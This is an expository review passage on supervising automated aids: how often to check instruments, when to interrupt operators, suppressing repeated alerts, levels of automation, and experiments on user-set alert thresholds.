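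The procedure uses a Bayesian method called preposterior analysis, which estimates the value of information before anyone collects it. The supervisor considers each reading a look might produce, how likely it is, and the best response to it. The value of the look is the average payoff from those responses minus the payoff from leaving the controls alone. This value is low right after a look, because little can have changed. It rises as the information gets older, until it exceeds the cost of looking.

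When an operator monitors several instruments, looking at one also delays looking at the others. Eisma and colleagues describe a model by Carbonell that treats the instruments as a queue. Each instrument's risk is the probability that its pointer will cross a limit, multiplied by how serious that would be. The risk grows with time since the last look, and the operator should look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

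A simple model shows how the costs determine an interval. This is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose faults arrive at a rate of λ per hour, each costs c per hour until the operator finds it, each look costs k, and the operator looks every T hours. Looking costs k/T per hour. A fault that starts at a random moment waits T/2 hours on average, so undetected faults cost λcT/2 per hour. The total is

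cost per hour = k/T + λcT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2k ÷ λc)

If a fault occurs every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1), an undetected fault costs 60 per hour, and each check costs 3, then the optimal interval between checks, T*, is one hour.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking, per hour | Cost of undetected faults, per hour | Total |
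|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 12 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 hour | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4 hours | 0.75 | 12 | 12.75 |

Checking four times as often as necessary, or only a quarter as often, roughly doubles the total cost. Smaller errors matter much less. An operator who thinks faults are twice as common as they are will choose an interval of about 42 minutes, which raises the cost by only 6%. This is reassuring because faults are so rare that it takes weeks to count enough of them to estimate their rate.

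The square root also means the interval should change less than the risk does. The surgical patient in the earlier example had four times the usual risk, so the nurse should check twice as often.

The model assumes that the operator will find any existing fault at the next look. If each look has only a 50% chance of finding a fault, the average wait before it is found triples from half an interval to one and a half, and the best interval falls from an hour to about 35 minutes. The model also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. If a fault does permanent damage after 15 minutes, an operator who looks hourly will find only a quarter of faults in time. The interval then has to be chosen to meet that deadline, and the operator should probably have an alert as well.

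An alert lets the operator look less often. Suppose the aid catches 75% of faults immediately, as the earlier monitor does at its best threshold. The operator then has to find only the other 25% by looking, and the best interval between looks doubles to two hours. The total cost falls from 6 to 3 per hour, plus the cost of answering alerts. If answering an alert costs as much as a look and reveals nothing else, slightly less than one false alarm an hour would cancel the saving.

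The operator should still check periodically, because a quarter of faults produce no alert and would otherwise continue until something else revealed them. This supports a combined design like Alhazmi's, in which alerts allow longer intervals between routine checks, but the intervals stay short enough to limit the damage from faults that trigger no alert.

### When to interrupt

A report also burdens the person who receives it, particularly if it arrives while they are doing something else. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, compared four ways of timing interruptions in an experiment with 36 people. Their main task was a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce three times over about 17 seconds and was lost if the player missed any bounce. The interruptions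 were short puzzles that involved matching by colour or shape. Each puzzle completely covered the game, which kept running underneath.

Each four-and-a-half-minute trial had 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles. All participants tried each method, after about an hour of practice:

- **Immediate:** the puzzle appeared as soon as it arrived.
- **Negotiated:** the screen flashed for 150 milliseconds, and the participant chose when to open the puzzle.
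- **Mediated:** the computer held puzzles back until there were few jumpers on the screen.
- **Scheduled:** the computer held puzzles back and presented them every 25 seconds.

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, concluded that negotiation was the best method overall, but that immediate interruption was best for work in which small differences in how promptly people handle an interruption are critical.

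Negotiation's advantage may come partly from letting participants leave the puzzles, as well as choose when to start them. They could send the puzzles to the background at any time, whereas with the other three methods they had to finish every waiting puzzle before they could see the game again. With the scheduled method, about seven puzzles would have built up during each 25-second wait, and jumpers kept falling. A scheduled method that let participants leave partway through might have done better. McFarlane also fixed the schedule at 25 seconds, so the comparison does not test a schedule that the user sets.

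Negotiation takes effort too. McFarlane cites work by Katz showing that users sometimes prefer an immediate interruption when deciding whether to accept it isn't worth the effort. Letting software decide avoids this effort, but then the operator has to supervise the software.

Batching, which means holding reports back to deliver several together, works like the scheduled method. The earlier formula can show when it is worthwhile. In another invented example, an aid produces 12 routine reports an hour. Each interruption causes a loss of 1.5, however many reports it brings, and each report adds a loss of 1 for every hour it waits. Delivering every report immediately causes a loss of 18 per hour. Delivering them every 30 minutes causes a loss of 6 per hour, 3 from the interruptions and 3 from the delay.

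If each report instead loses 60 for every hour it waits, batching is worse than immediate delivery. Even at the best interval, about four minutes, the loss would be 46 per hour, compared with 18 for immediate delivery. An aid with both kinds of report should deliver the urgent ones at once and batch the rest, because a single interval would cause either needless interruptions or dangerous delays.

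Wilkins and colleagues describe the same trade-off by distinguishing the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it could improve a decision. The value of an alert also depends on what the interruption would disturb, so even important information may not justify an alert if the operator is dealing with something more serious. Their program for soldiers and vehicles sorts alerts into four priorities, and they suggest it could present only the highest during fast-paced action. But the program might also repeat something the operator was told long ago if it is crucial to an upcoming decision.

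### Stopping an aid from repeating itself

An aid that checks several times a second will detect the same problem repeatedly. If a vehicle leaves its planned route, for example, every new position report shows that it is still off the route. The program that Wilkins and colleagues built for army units monitors hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and it would overwhelm a commander if it had no rules about repeating alerts. It has several such rules, and the user can adjust their settings.

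After an alert, the program suppresses others of the same type about the same objects for 90 seconds if they concern enemy activity and 120 seconds if they concern friendly units. It also treats a recent alert as a reason to hold back similar ones, on the assumption that the commander still remembers it. By default, an alert stops counting for this purpose after 12 minutes.

Another rule requires a larger deviation before a second alert. The program first alerts when a unit is 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late, and the user can set a ratio or a series of further thresholds for repeats. For example, with a ratio of two, a unit that drifts steadily to a kilometre off its route would produce alerts at 150, 300 and 600 metres. If the unit stopped drifting, the commander would get no more alerts. Repeats generally get a lower priority than the first alert.

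The program also merges related alerts. If several squads in a platoon have the same problem, the commander can get one alert about the platoon. The program groups all nearby enemy threats to a unit and sends an alert only when their combined strength changes significantly or the nearest one gets significantly closer.

Wilkins and colleagues tested the program with a detailed military simulator. The most demanding part was a 90-minute battle that generated over 45,000 events. The program gave a battalion commander 73 alerts, or one every 74 seconds. A company commander got 36, and a platoon leader, who had a much smaller plan to follow, got 7. The research team and its military experts judged that the program had caught every important situation, that fewer than 10% of alerts were unwanted, and that none of the unwanted alerts had the highest priority.

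These figures are encouraging, but the program's developers helped to judge it, and they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. They also had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make a typical user perform worse or switch the program off. The test covered only the alerts themselves, so it gives no evidence about which gaps commanders would choose or whether they would choose well.

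Alarm designers use two other rules for readings that hover around a limit. An on-delay requires a reading to stay past the limit for some time before the alarm sounds. A deadband sets a separate limit for ending the alarm. If an oxygen alarm starts below 90% and ends only above 92%, a reading that wavers between 89% and 91% causes one alarm instead of a new one each time it drops below 90%. Alhazmi used both rules in the chemical plant, where each new alarm could use up one of the supervisor's 12 decisions.

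All these rules save attention by withholding information, and a poor setting can withhold something new. Suppose a unit comes dangerously close to friendly forces, moves away, and does so again 20 seconds after the first alert. If the program waits 120 seconds between alerts, the commander might not hear about the second danger for another 100 seconds. The users of this program had asked for alerts within 5 seconds of new information. As with a higher threshold, the user will notice that there are fewer alerts before noticing what they missed. A safer design would end the wait early if the first problem clears or the situation gets much worse, and would keep the suppressed alerts in a list that the operator can open.

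## Levels of automation and who may change them

The alerting program for army units automatically selects which repeated alerts to hold back, but the commander still gives every order. Raising its level of automation would be a bigger change than adjusting a threshold or an interval, because at higher levels the machine also acts.

### Ten levels

The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Divers were then close to the limits of what they could safely do, and nobody could build a robot to handle unfamiliar underwater jobs alone, so a person and a computer had to share the work. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

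The table paraphrases a 1987 version of Sheridan's list, reproduced in Prinzel's (2003) NASA report *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*. The right-hand column applies the list to a hypothetical bedside monitor that can also control a patient's oxygen supply.

| Level | What the computer does | When a patient's oxygen saturation falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The nurse works out what to do and does it |
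| 2 | Lists all the options | The monitor lists every possible response |
| 3 | Narrows the options | It shows the three likeliest responses |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It suggests more oxygen |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It gives more oxygen once the nurse agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | It gives more oxygen after 30 seconds unless the nurse stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It gives more oxygen and notifies the nurse |
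| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It records the change for a nurse who looks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It notifies the nurse only of changes it classes as important |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | The nurse gets no notice and has no override |

An ordinary patient monitor is hard to place on this scale because its level depends on the task. It measures the patient's oxygen and sounds an alarm but offers no treatment options, so for treatment it is at level 1, the same as having no monitor. For raising the alarm, it is at level 7, because it acts without needing approval and always alerts the nurse.

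### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this problem by rating four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can range from manual to fully automatic. The table shows where three versions of the monitor fall on this scheme.

| Stage | Ordinary monitor | Monitor that advises | Monitor that can act |
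|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Takes readings automatically | The same | The same |
| Analysing | Compares each reading with a limit | Also estimates the likely cause | Also estimates the likely cause |
| Deciding | Nurse decides | Suggests a response | Chooses a response |
| Acting | Nurse acts | Nurse acts | Acts after 30 seconds unless the nurse stops it |

The ordinary monitor now has a high level of automation in the first stage, a fairly high level in the second, and none in the last two. Moving its alert threshold changes which readings cause an alarm but not the level of automation at any stage.

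*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) recommends high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, but only a moderate level for high-risk decisions unless the aid is perfectly reliable. It supports this with an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants chose friendly units to engage enemy units on a simulated battlefield. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as distances. Of the three versions that made recommendations, one ranked every pairing, one gave the top three and one gave only the best. The recommendations were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

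Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the list of facts did, and recommending a single best choice helped most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, probably because people stopped checking an aid that was rarely wrong. Mistakes on a battlefield can do serious harm, which is the reason for leaving the final choice to a person, but an aid that is right four times in five may still be worth having where mistakes matter less.

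### How a level can change

The designer can fix the level of automation or let the operator or the machine change it. Either the operator or the machine can also propose a change for the other to confirm. For example, a driver might press a button for automated steering, and the car might then engage it only if the road is suitable.

For military robots, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the machine should at first either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. It should act without permission only for certain safety responses. These arrangements correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7 of the older scale, applied to the decision to change the level of automation. An operator may therefore fully control a task but have little say over when the machine takes over.

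*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) separates authority (control over how a task is done) from responsibility for its outcome. If a machine can change the level of automation but a nurse is responsible for the patient, the nurse may be unable to meet that responsibility, and the level's number does not show this problem.

Feigh and colleagues also sort the triggers for a change into five families. The examples are mostly theirs:

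| Trigger | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A pilot asks for help, or a brain-wave recording suggests overload | Asking takes attention, and measurements can be wrong |
| System | A car changes its steering response at high speed | The system's state may say little about how the person is coping |
| Environment | An aircraft detects hostile radar and starts its defences | The designer has to foresee the event |
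| Task or mission | An airliner holds back minor warnings during take-off and landing | The machine has to know which task is under way |
| Time or place | An aircraft comes within 10 miles of its descent point | The operator may not need help then |

Measuring the operator's performance can take tens of seconds or several minutes to reveal a problem, although it seems the most direct trigger for changing the level of automation. Heart, eye and brain signals respond faster, but in 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo thought that nobody had yet reliably shown them to be suitable for rough field conditions.

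A system also needs a rule for when to change back. Feigh and colleagues found that earlier work had focused more on starting automation than on ending it, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly had caused accidents. When high workload triggers automation that then reduces the workload, the reason for switching it on disappears. If it switches on and off at the same workload level, it may keep handing the task back and forth. A deadband, as in oxygen alarms, would reduce this.

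### Who should make the change

The arguments for letting operators set the level of automation concern authority and predictability. Operators who choose the level know what the machine is about to do, and they may know things about the situation that it can't detect. Those who value their manual skill may also reject a computer's decision about when they should use that skill. Billings and Woods, critics of adaptive automation in aircraft, warned in 1994 that people may be unable to predict a system that changes itself. An unexpected change could add to the workload it was supposed to reduce.

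Changing the level of automation takes an operator's attention, often when they have the least to spare. Rouse, who developed the idea of adaptive aids, argued in 1988 that the aid would probably have to start the change, because the person who needs help is already overloaded. Research on scheduling supports this. Tulga and Sheridan found that very busy people don't plan ahead, and Moray and colleagues found that working out the best order for tasks can use up the time the better order would save.

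An example with invented numbers compares an operator and a machine changing the level of automation. Suppose a higher level saves the operator 10 minutes of work in each busy spell. If the operator takes 2 minutes to set it and manages to do so in six spells out of ten, the average saving is 4.8 minutes per spell. A machine that detects nine busy spells out of ten saves an average of 9 minutes per spell. But if it also makes one needless change for every two spells, and each takes the operator 6 minutes to notice and undo, the average saving falls to 6 minutes.

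The machine could instead propose each change. Suppose the operator overlooks a third of the proposals and judges the rest correctly, taking a minute for each. The last column of the table shows the results if a needless change wastes 20 minutes instead of 6.

| Who changes the level | Minutes saved per busy spell, needless change costs 6 | Minutes saved per busy spell, needless change costs 20 |
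|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Machine | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Machine, if the operator approves | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Machine, unless the operator vetoes | 7.1 | 4.7 |

A veto works best when surprises do little harm, because proposals the operator overlooks still take effect and most of them are useful. Requiring approval is safer when surprises could do serious harm. The assumption that operators judge every proposal correctly is optimistic, given how often Rovira's participants followed bad advice, and it favours both kinds of proposal.

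Some experiments have found benefits when the system controls when automation turns on. Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a program that planned aircraft descents. Pupil and heart-rate measurements showed lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. In a simulation with several robotic vehicles, Parasuraman and colleagues switched on automatic target recognition if a participant noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. These participants then noticed more changes than those who got the same help at a fixed time. Both experiments compared adaptive switching with a schedule or a permanent setting, so they don't show whether operators could have made equally good choices. Later experiments on operators' choices address that question more directly.

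### Delegating through plays

Miller and Parasuraman proposed delegation as a way to keep the operator in charge with less effort. As Feigh and colleagues summarise it, the operator chooses which tasks to hand over, how the machine should do them, and how much to monitor, approve and review. Each task breaks down into smaller ones, each of which can have its own level of automation.

Specifying all this during an emergency would take too long, so the operator and the machine can use plays. As in team sports, a play is a named plan agreed in advance. A person supervising uncrewed boats might call a play for following a suspicious ship. One boat would keep watch from behind, another would move ahead, and both would need the operator's approval before going closer than a set distance. The operator could change that distance when calling the play without changing the rest of the plan.

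One command therefore sets several levels at once, and the operator makes most of the decisions beforehand, when there is time to think. But someone has to foresee the situation. If no play fits, the operator must assemble a plan by hand or call a play that is nearly right, in which case the machine may do something the operator had forgotten the play included. Some early evidence from simulations suggests that delegation helps people supervise several vehicles, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cautioned that the benefit might not persist under high workload and stress.

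### Do levels help designers?

Researchers hoped that levels would also predict how people perform. In Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Wickens sets out the usual prediction that a greater degree of automation, meaning a higher level or a later stage, improves routine work and reduces workload. But operators are also expected to lose track of what is happening and cope worse when the automation fails. If this held reliably, a designer could choose a level by deciding how much routine performance to give up for better recovery from failures.

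Kaber, who had run many of the experiments on levels, defended the approach in a 2018 position paper but wanted to reform it. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) proposes describing how people actually respond at each level and using the results to build more detailed frameworks. One example was a finer version of the driving-automation levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

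In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that designers should consider dropping levels. By their account, Kaber accepted that the experiments disagreed but thought levels were "handy" and that researchers shouldn't discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning asked how handy a model could be if it predicted poorly, and doubted that more detail would fix the problem.

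Jamieson and Skraaning took their main evidence from a review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments, which had supported the usual prediction. Only four of the 18 included participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators to these four. Across the five studies, they listed 15 correlations between the degree of automation and an outcome such as workload or performance. Twelve were zero, and only one of the other three fitted the prediction. In that one, airline pilots did better at routine work with more automation. The military personnel did worse at routine work with more automation, and the nuclear operators were more aware of the situation, not less as predicted.

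This evidence is weaker than it looks because the method ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so an experiment too small to detect a real effect would also score zero. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves had doubts about the ranking method. Their table shows little support for the prediction among skilled workers, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

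Their examples from industry are harder to answer. A US aviation working group found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels for pilots, then dropped them. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had studied two schemes of levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody did.

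Rating each function separately, as in the 2000 scheme, would answer the airlines' objection. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this and warned that it could lead to a separate description for every system, with no general predictions. They also raised design questions that levels of automation do not answer, such as whether the crew of a highly automated plant should deal with many separate machine agents or one that coordinates them.

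Wickens had already accepted in 2013 that the usual trade-off was not inevitable, because clear displays and good training might help people recover from failures. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that a model of the trade-off could meet some of Kaber's concerns if it were simplified in some respects and elaborated in others. Each added condition may make the model more accurate, but it also makes the prediction depend less on the level of automation.

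Sheridan argues in defence that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design. That argument covers the original ten levels, but not the 2000 scheme, which Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Levels are easier to defend as a way to state who may do what. A hospital that buys a monitor able to change a patient's oxygen still has to specify whether the monitor needs the nurse's approval to do so, even if nobody can predict from that choice how well the nurse will perform.

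### What newer frameworks keep

Recent work uses levels mainly in this descriptive way. *Designing by Degree* (Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) starts from an eight-level NASA scale and gives each level a name, from "human" to "mission delegation". At level 5, "play delegation", the machine picks a prepared play that fits the operator's goals and constraints, and the operator has a limited time to veto it. The framework also marks whether the person is in the loop (taking part in decisions), on the loop (watching and able to intervene) or out of the loop.

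Van Tuijn and colleagues designed interfaces at two of the levels for supervising uncrewed naval boats, and two experts tried them in a scenario that became more urgent. Neither level was best throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, in which the machine gathers and interprets information with little supervision and ranks possible actions for the operator. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but needs approval for safety-critical ones. Two more experts preferred different levels for different stages, which fits the 2000 scheme. The researchers consulted four experts in all to check whether the design made sense to naval specialists, and they acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits.

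Their design lets a team choose before a mission which actions need approval, and lock some of those actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. But the "human-approved" mode also lets the machine proceed when a visible countdown runs out. This is level 6 on Sheridan's scale, a veto, so an action can proceed without approval if the operator is too busy to respond. The mode's name would mislead someone choosing between modes, because they need to know what happens if they do not answer.

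The older scales also fit the permissions of an AI agent. An action that needs approval is at level 5, and one that the agent takes and reports afterwards is at level 7. Many operators would let an agent read files freely but require approval before it deletes any. Reading is mostly acquiring information and deleting is acting, so these permissions set different levels for different stages.

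## Experiments in which users set the alert threshold

Meyer and Sheridan doubt that users who are allowed to set an alert threshold can usually set it well. Several experiments have tested this by giving some people control of a threshold or a similar setting and comparing their results with those of people who had no control.

### Users compared with a setting chosen for them

*An empirical study of adaptive warnings* (Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, 1998) was one of the first such studies. According to Botzer and colleagues, some participants adjusted a warning system's threshold themselves, while others had a system that set the best threshold automatically. The two groups performed almost equally well, even though those who set their own threshold moved it the wrong way about 30% of the time.

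Both results can be true if the wrong moves were small, because total cost changes slowly near the best threshold. The hypothetical monitor from the earlier examples has its lowest total cost, 213, at a threshold of 1.32. The total rises only to 230 at a threshold of 1.0 and to 224 at 1.6. A designer could reduce wrong moves by marking a recommended setting on the scale, so that users can see when they are moving away from it. Lehto and colleagues compared manual with automatic control, so their results don't show how people would use a recommendation they could ignore.

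Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, compared two versions of a decision support system (DSS) for forecasting. One version let users change the look of the screen, try several forecasting models and pick one. The other had a fixed screen and chose the best model automatically, and the researchers told its users why this was an advantage. Users of either version could accept the forecast or drag it to a new position on a graph.

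Giving people control made them much more satisfied with the forecasts, but they picked a poor model about half the time, and their final forecasts were slightly less accurate overall. They didn't rate the program as noticeably easier to use or more useful.

Both groups had a good forecasting model, so model quality can't explain why people who picked a nearly optimal one did much better than those who were automatically given the best one. Choosing a model may have made people more willing to leave its forecasts alone, or people who are good at choosing models may also be good at correcting forecasts. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants sorted themselves into good and bad choosers. It also can't show whether the extra satisfaction came from choosing the model or from rearranging the screen, which does no harm.

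A program that let users choose only among models with a good record might keep most of their satisfaction and prevent most of the bad choices. The equivalent for an alert threshold is to let users set it within a bounded range. Lawrence and colleagues did not test a restricted choice.

In *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, Wiczorek and Zirk (2019) tested user control in a simulated computer-security task. One group used a warning system with a fixed low threshold, and another group chose the threshold. The group that chose trusted the system more, reported a lower workload, complied with more alarms and performed better.

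However, users preferred high thresholds, so the benefit may have come from having a higher threshold rather than from choosing it. A third group with a fixed high threshold would have settled this. The result is still relevant to real products, because most of them also have low thresholds. People who took more financial risks chose higher thresholds, so two operators with the same job might choose different settings for reasons unrelated to the job.

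### A slider in a quality-control task

In the two most detailed experiments, by Botzer and colleagues, students decided whether to manufacture or discard each product in a series. A red cue meant the product was probably faulty, and a green cue meant it was probably intact. The students had no other evidence about each product, and they could set the threshold for the red cue by moving a line along a bar.

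The first experiment had 72 industrial engineering students. After a practice batch, each worked through four batches of 40 products and could move the alert threshold after every ten products. The fault rate was 15% in two batches and 85% in the other two. At each fault rate, students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm in one batch, and the penalties were reversed in the other. Correct decisions earned no points. The screen showed the fault rate and penalties throughout, and after each decision the students learned whether they had been right. They could earn up to about $7.

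The students thus had the information that Meyer and Sheridan describe as hard to collect. Three groups got different help in judging a threshold. One group saw the predictive values for each position of the line, meaning the chance that a red cue or a green cue would be right. Another saw the cue's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the third saw neither set of figures.

The table compares their results with some simple alternatives. The calculated rows use the experiment's costs and the cue's accuracy.

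| How the threshold was set | Average loss per product |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for every batch (calculated) | about 5 |
| Students who saw predictive values | 8.7 |
| Line left in the middle, cue always followed (calculated) | about 9.4 |
| Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates | 9.9 |
| Students who saw neither | 11.8 |
| Cue ignored, same decision for the whole batch (calculated) | about 12.8 |

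Students who saw no probabilities did little better than someone who ignored the cue and discarded every product when faults were common and made every product when they were rare. These students would have lost less by leaving the line in the middle and following the cue. Students who saw predictive values did better but still lost much more than necessary. Among the three groups, the only statistically significant difference was between students who saw predictive values and those who saw no probabilities.

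Some of the loss came from students overruling the cue. Because they had no other evidence, they should always have followed it, but they did so only 90% to 95% of the time. They were more likely to doubt a red cue when faults were rare and a green cue when faults were common.

Most of the remaining loss came from the thresholds. The next table gives the average settings on the experiment's scale, the natural logarithm of β, which ran from −4 to 4. Zero is the middle of the bar, and higher numbers mean fewer red cues.

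| Fault rate | Costlier error | Best setting | With predictive values | With hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0.0 |

On average, the students moved the threshold in the right direction, but usually not far enough. When the fault rate changed, the best setting moved by about 3.5, while students across all three groups moved the threshold by an average of 1.9. Those who saw predictive values moved it by about 3.6. When the costs changed, the best setting moved by 1.7, but students moved the threshold by less than 0.5 on average, and those who saw predictive values moved it by 0.2.

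The second experiment tested this difference directly with 57 students. Its basic batch had a fault rate of 30% and costly false alarms, and its best threshold setting was 1.7. A second batch differed from it only in the fault rate and a third only in the costs, and the best setting for both was −0.9. The order of the batches varied between students. Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold by 2.9 when the fault rate changed, slightly more than the 2.6 needed, but by only 0.9 when the costs changed. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates moved it by about 0.9 in both cases.

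The groups ranked in the same order as before. The average loss was 7.5 with predictive values, 9.5 with hit and false-alarm rates, and 12.8 with neither. This time both displays were significantly better than no display, but the difference between the two was again not significant.

### Why predictive values helped

Botzer and colleagues asked the students in the second experiment how they had chosen their settings. A common answer was that they looked for a position where one probability was about 95% and the other about 85%. The average settings in both experiments were consistent with this, with one probability near 95% and the other usually at least 80%.

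This habit works quite well because predictive values depend on the fault rate. When only 15% of products are faulty, green cues are easily right 95% of the time, but red cues are right 80% of the time only if the threshold is high. When 85% are faulty, red cues are easily right, and the students have to lower the threshold to make green cues trustworthy. By keeping both numbers high, the students adjusted for the fault rate without calculating anything.

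The same habit works poorly with hit and false-alarm rates, which do not change with the fault rate. To catch at least 80% of faulty products and pass at least 80% of intact ones, a student had to keep the setting between about −1 and 1, whatever the fault rate. Two of the four best settings in the first experiment were well outside that range.

Students in all three groups spent about the same time on each setting, around 17 seconds at first and 10 seconds by the end of a batch, so effort doesn't explain the difference. Those who saw probabilities tried more positions in that time, especially at the start, and those who saw predictive values tried the most.

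The habit also explains why students who saw predictive values largely ignored costs. When faults were rare and misses were costly, more than a quarter of red cues would have been false at the best threshold, which the students apparently found hard to accept. Botzer and colleagues found that students chose worse thresholds with predictive values than with the other displays when the best threshold depended strongly on costs.

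The problem could be much worse when faults are rare. If one product in 1,000 were faulty, a student who insisted that 80% of red cues be right would catch fewer than one fault in 20. The hospital in the earlier monitor example made the same mistake when it wanted 80% of alerts to be true. Botzer and colleagues did not test very low fault rates, and they note that people might choose thresholds differently at such rates.

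The participants might have aimed for 95% because they had all taken statistics courses, where 5% is the usual cut-off for a significant result, although none mentioned this. Nurses or security guards might aim for a different number.

Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating and setting thresholds automatically where possible, and showing users the predictive values if they must set thresholds by hand. The students responded well to the fault rate but badly to costs, which suggests that an organisation could decide how serious each error is, and the operator could tell the aid how likely a problem is for a particular patient or product. The aid would then calculate the threshold, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

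### Does the best threshold depend on the user?

In the quality-control task, one threshold was best for everyone because the cue was the only evidence users had. Users who also have their own evidence may each need a different threshold. Gadala and colleagues tested this with 47 people, mostly students, who corrected spelling in four passages of about 650 words each. Participants had 6 minutes for each easy passage and 9 for each difficult one.

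A simulated spell-checker highlighted suspicious words but suggested no corrections. It had two thresholds, which the researchers presented as two different tools. In an easy passage with 13 misspellings, the more responsive version highlighted all 13, as well as nine correct words. The less responsive version highlighted seven misspellings and three correct words. Each version therefore made nine errors, but six of the less responsive version's errors were missed misspellings, mostly words such as "there" in place of "their".

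On average, the threshold hardly mattered. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the more responsive version and 7.5 with the less responsive one. In difficult passages, the figures were 11.6 and 12.0. These averages hide larger differences between users:

| | Easy passages | Difficult passages |
|---|---|---|
| Abler editors | 30% fewer errors with the more responsive version | Little difference |
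| Less able editors | Fewer errors with the less responsive version | Fewer errors with the more responsive version |

One possible reason for the small effect on more able editors in difficult passages is that some words were too hard for them even when the tool highlighted those words correctly.

The statistical evidence for these patterns is mixed. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better threshold depended on the user's ability, and only one was significant. That test measured ability by errors in the same four passages, and the result was no longer significant when the researchers used a separate dictation test instead. The evidence that the better threshold depends on ability and difficulty together is stronger, with significant results in three of four tests. The 30% figure may still be too high for a new group of users.

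At the end of the experiment, 35 participants stated which threshold they preferred, and they did not reliably prefer the one that had worked better for them. More able users were no better at choosing, nor were people for whom the choice made a bigger difference. With only 35 answers, the experiment could have missed a modest tendency to choose well. Participants also never set a threshold themselves, and they stated their preference without seeing their results.

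Gadala and colleagues suggest that suppliers and employers test an aid with its likely users and turn the results into recommendations. A trucking company, for example, could have rules for setting each driver's collision alarm. Hologic's tool for detecting breast cancer has offered nine combinations of settings, and a hospital could measure which works best for each radiologist. The spell-checking experiment shows that such recommendations might help, but it didn't test them, because nobody used the results to choose thresholds for a new group.

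### Sliders in machine-learning tools

Software developers usually describe the same trade-off as one between precision (the positive predictive value) and recall (the hit rate). Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, represented it with a slider in an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. Users could click a highlight for a shortcut to add the meeting to a calendar. The slider was labelled as giving fewer detections at one end and more at the other, with a short warning about the errors to expect and a picture showing correct and incorrect detections as green and red dots.

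In their first study, the researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 116 after an attention check. Of those who had the slider, 87% moved it. People with the slider rated their control over the assistant at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for people without it.

The second study included 325 people after similar checks. Each handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which were correct on half the emails. One version made eight false detections and missed two requests, while the other made two false detections and missed eight. Kocielnik and colleagues expected people to prefer the version with fewer false detections, but people thought the version with more was about 13 percentage points more accurate, and they were more willing to use it.

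The likely reason is that readers in this task could ignore a needless highlight at once, but had to find a missed request and enter the date and time by hand. In Wiczorek and Zirk's security task, users preferred high thresholds, which give fewer false alarms. People's dislike of false alarms therefore seems to depend on how much trouble each one causes, as well as on how many there are.

Some participants saw the slider before they started on the emails. Among people using the version of the assistant that missed more requests, willingness to use it fell by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale for those who had seen the slider, compared with 0.8 points for those who had seen nothing. These groups were small, with 18 and 23 people. The slider made no clear difference with the other version.

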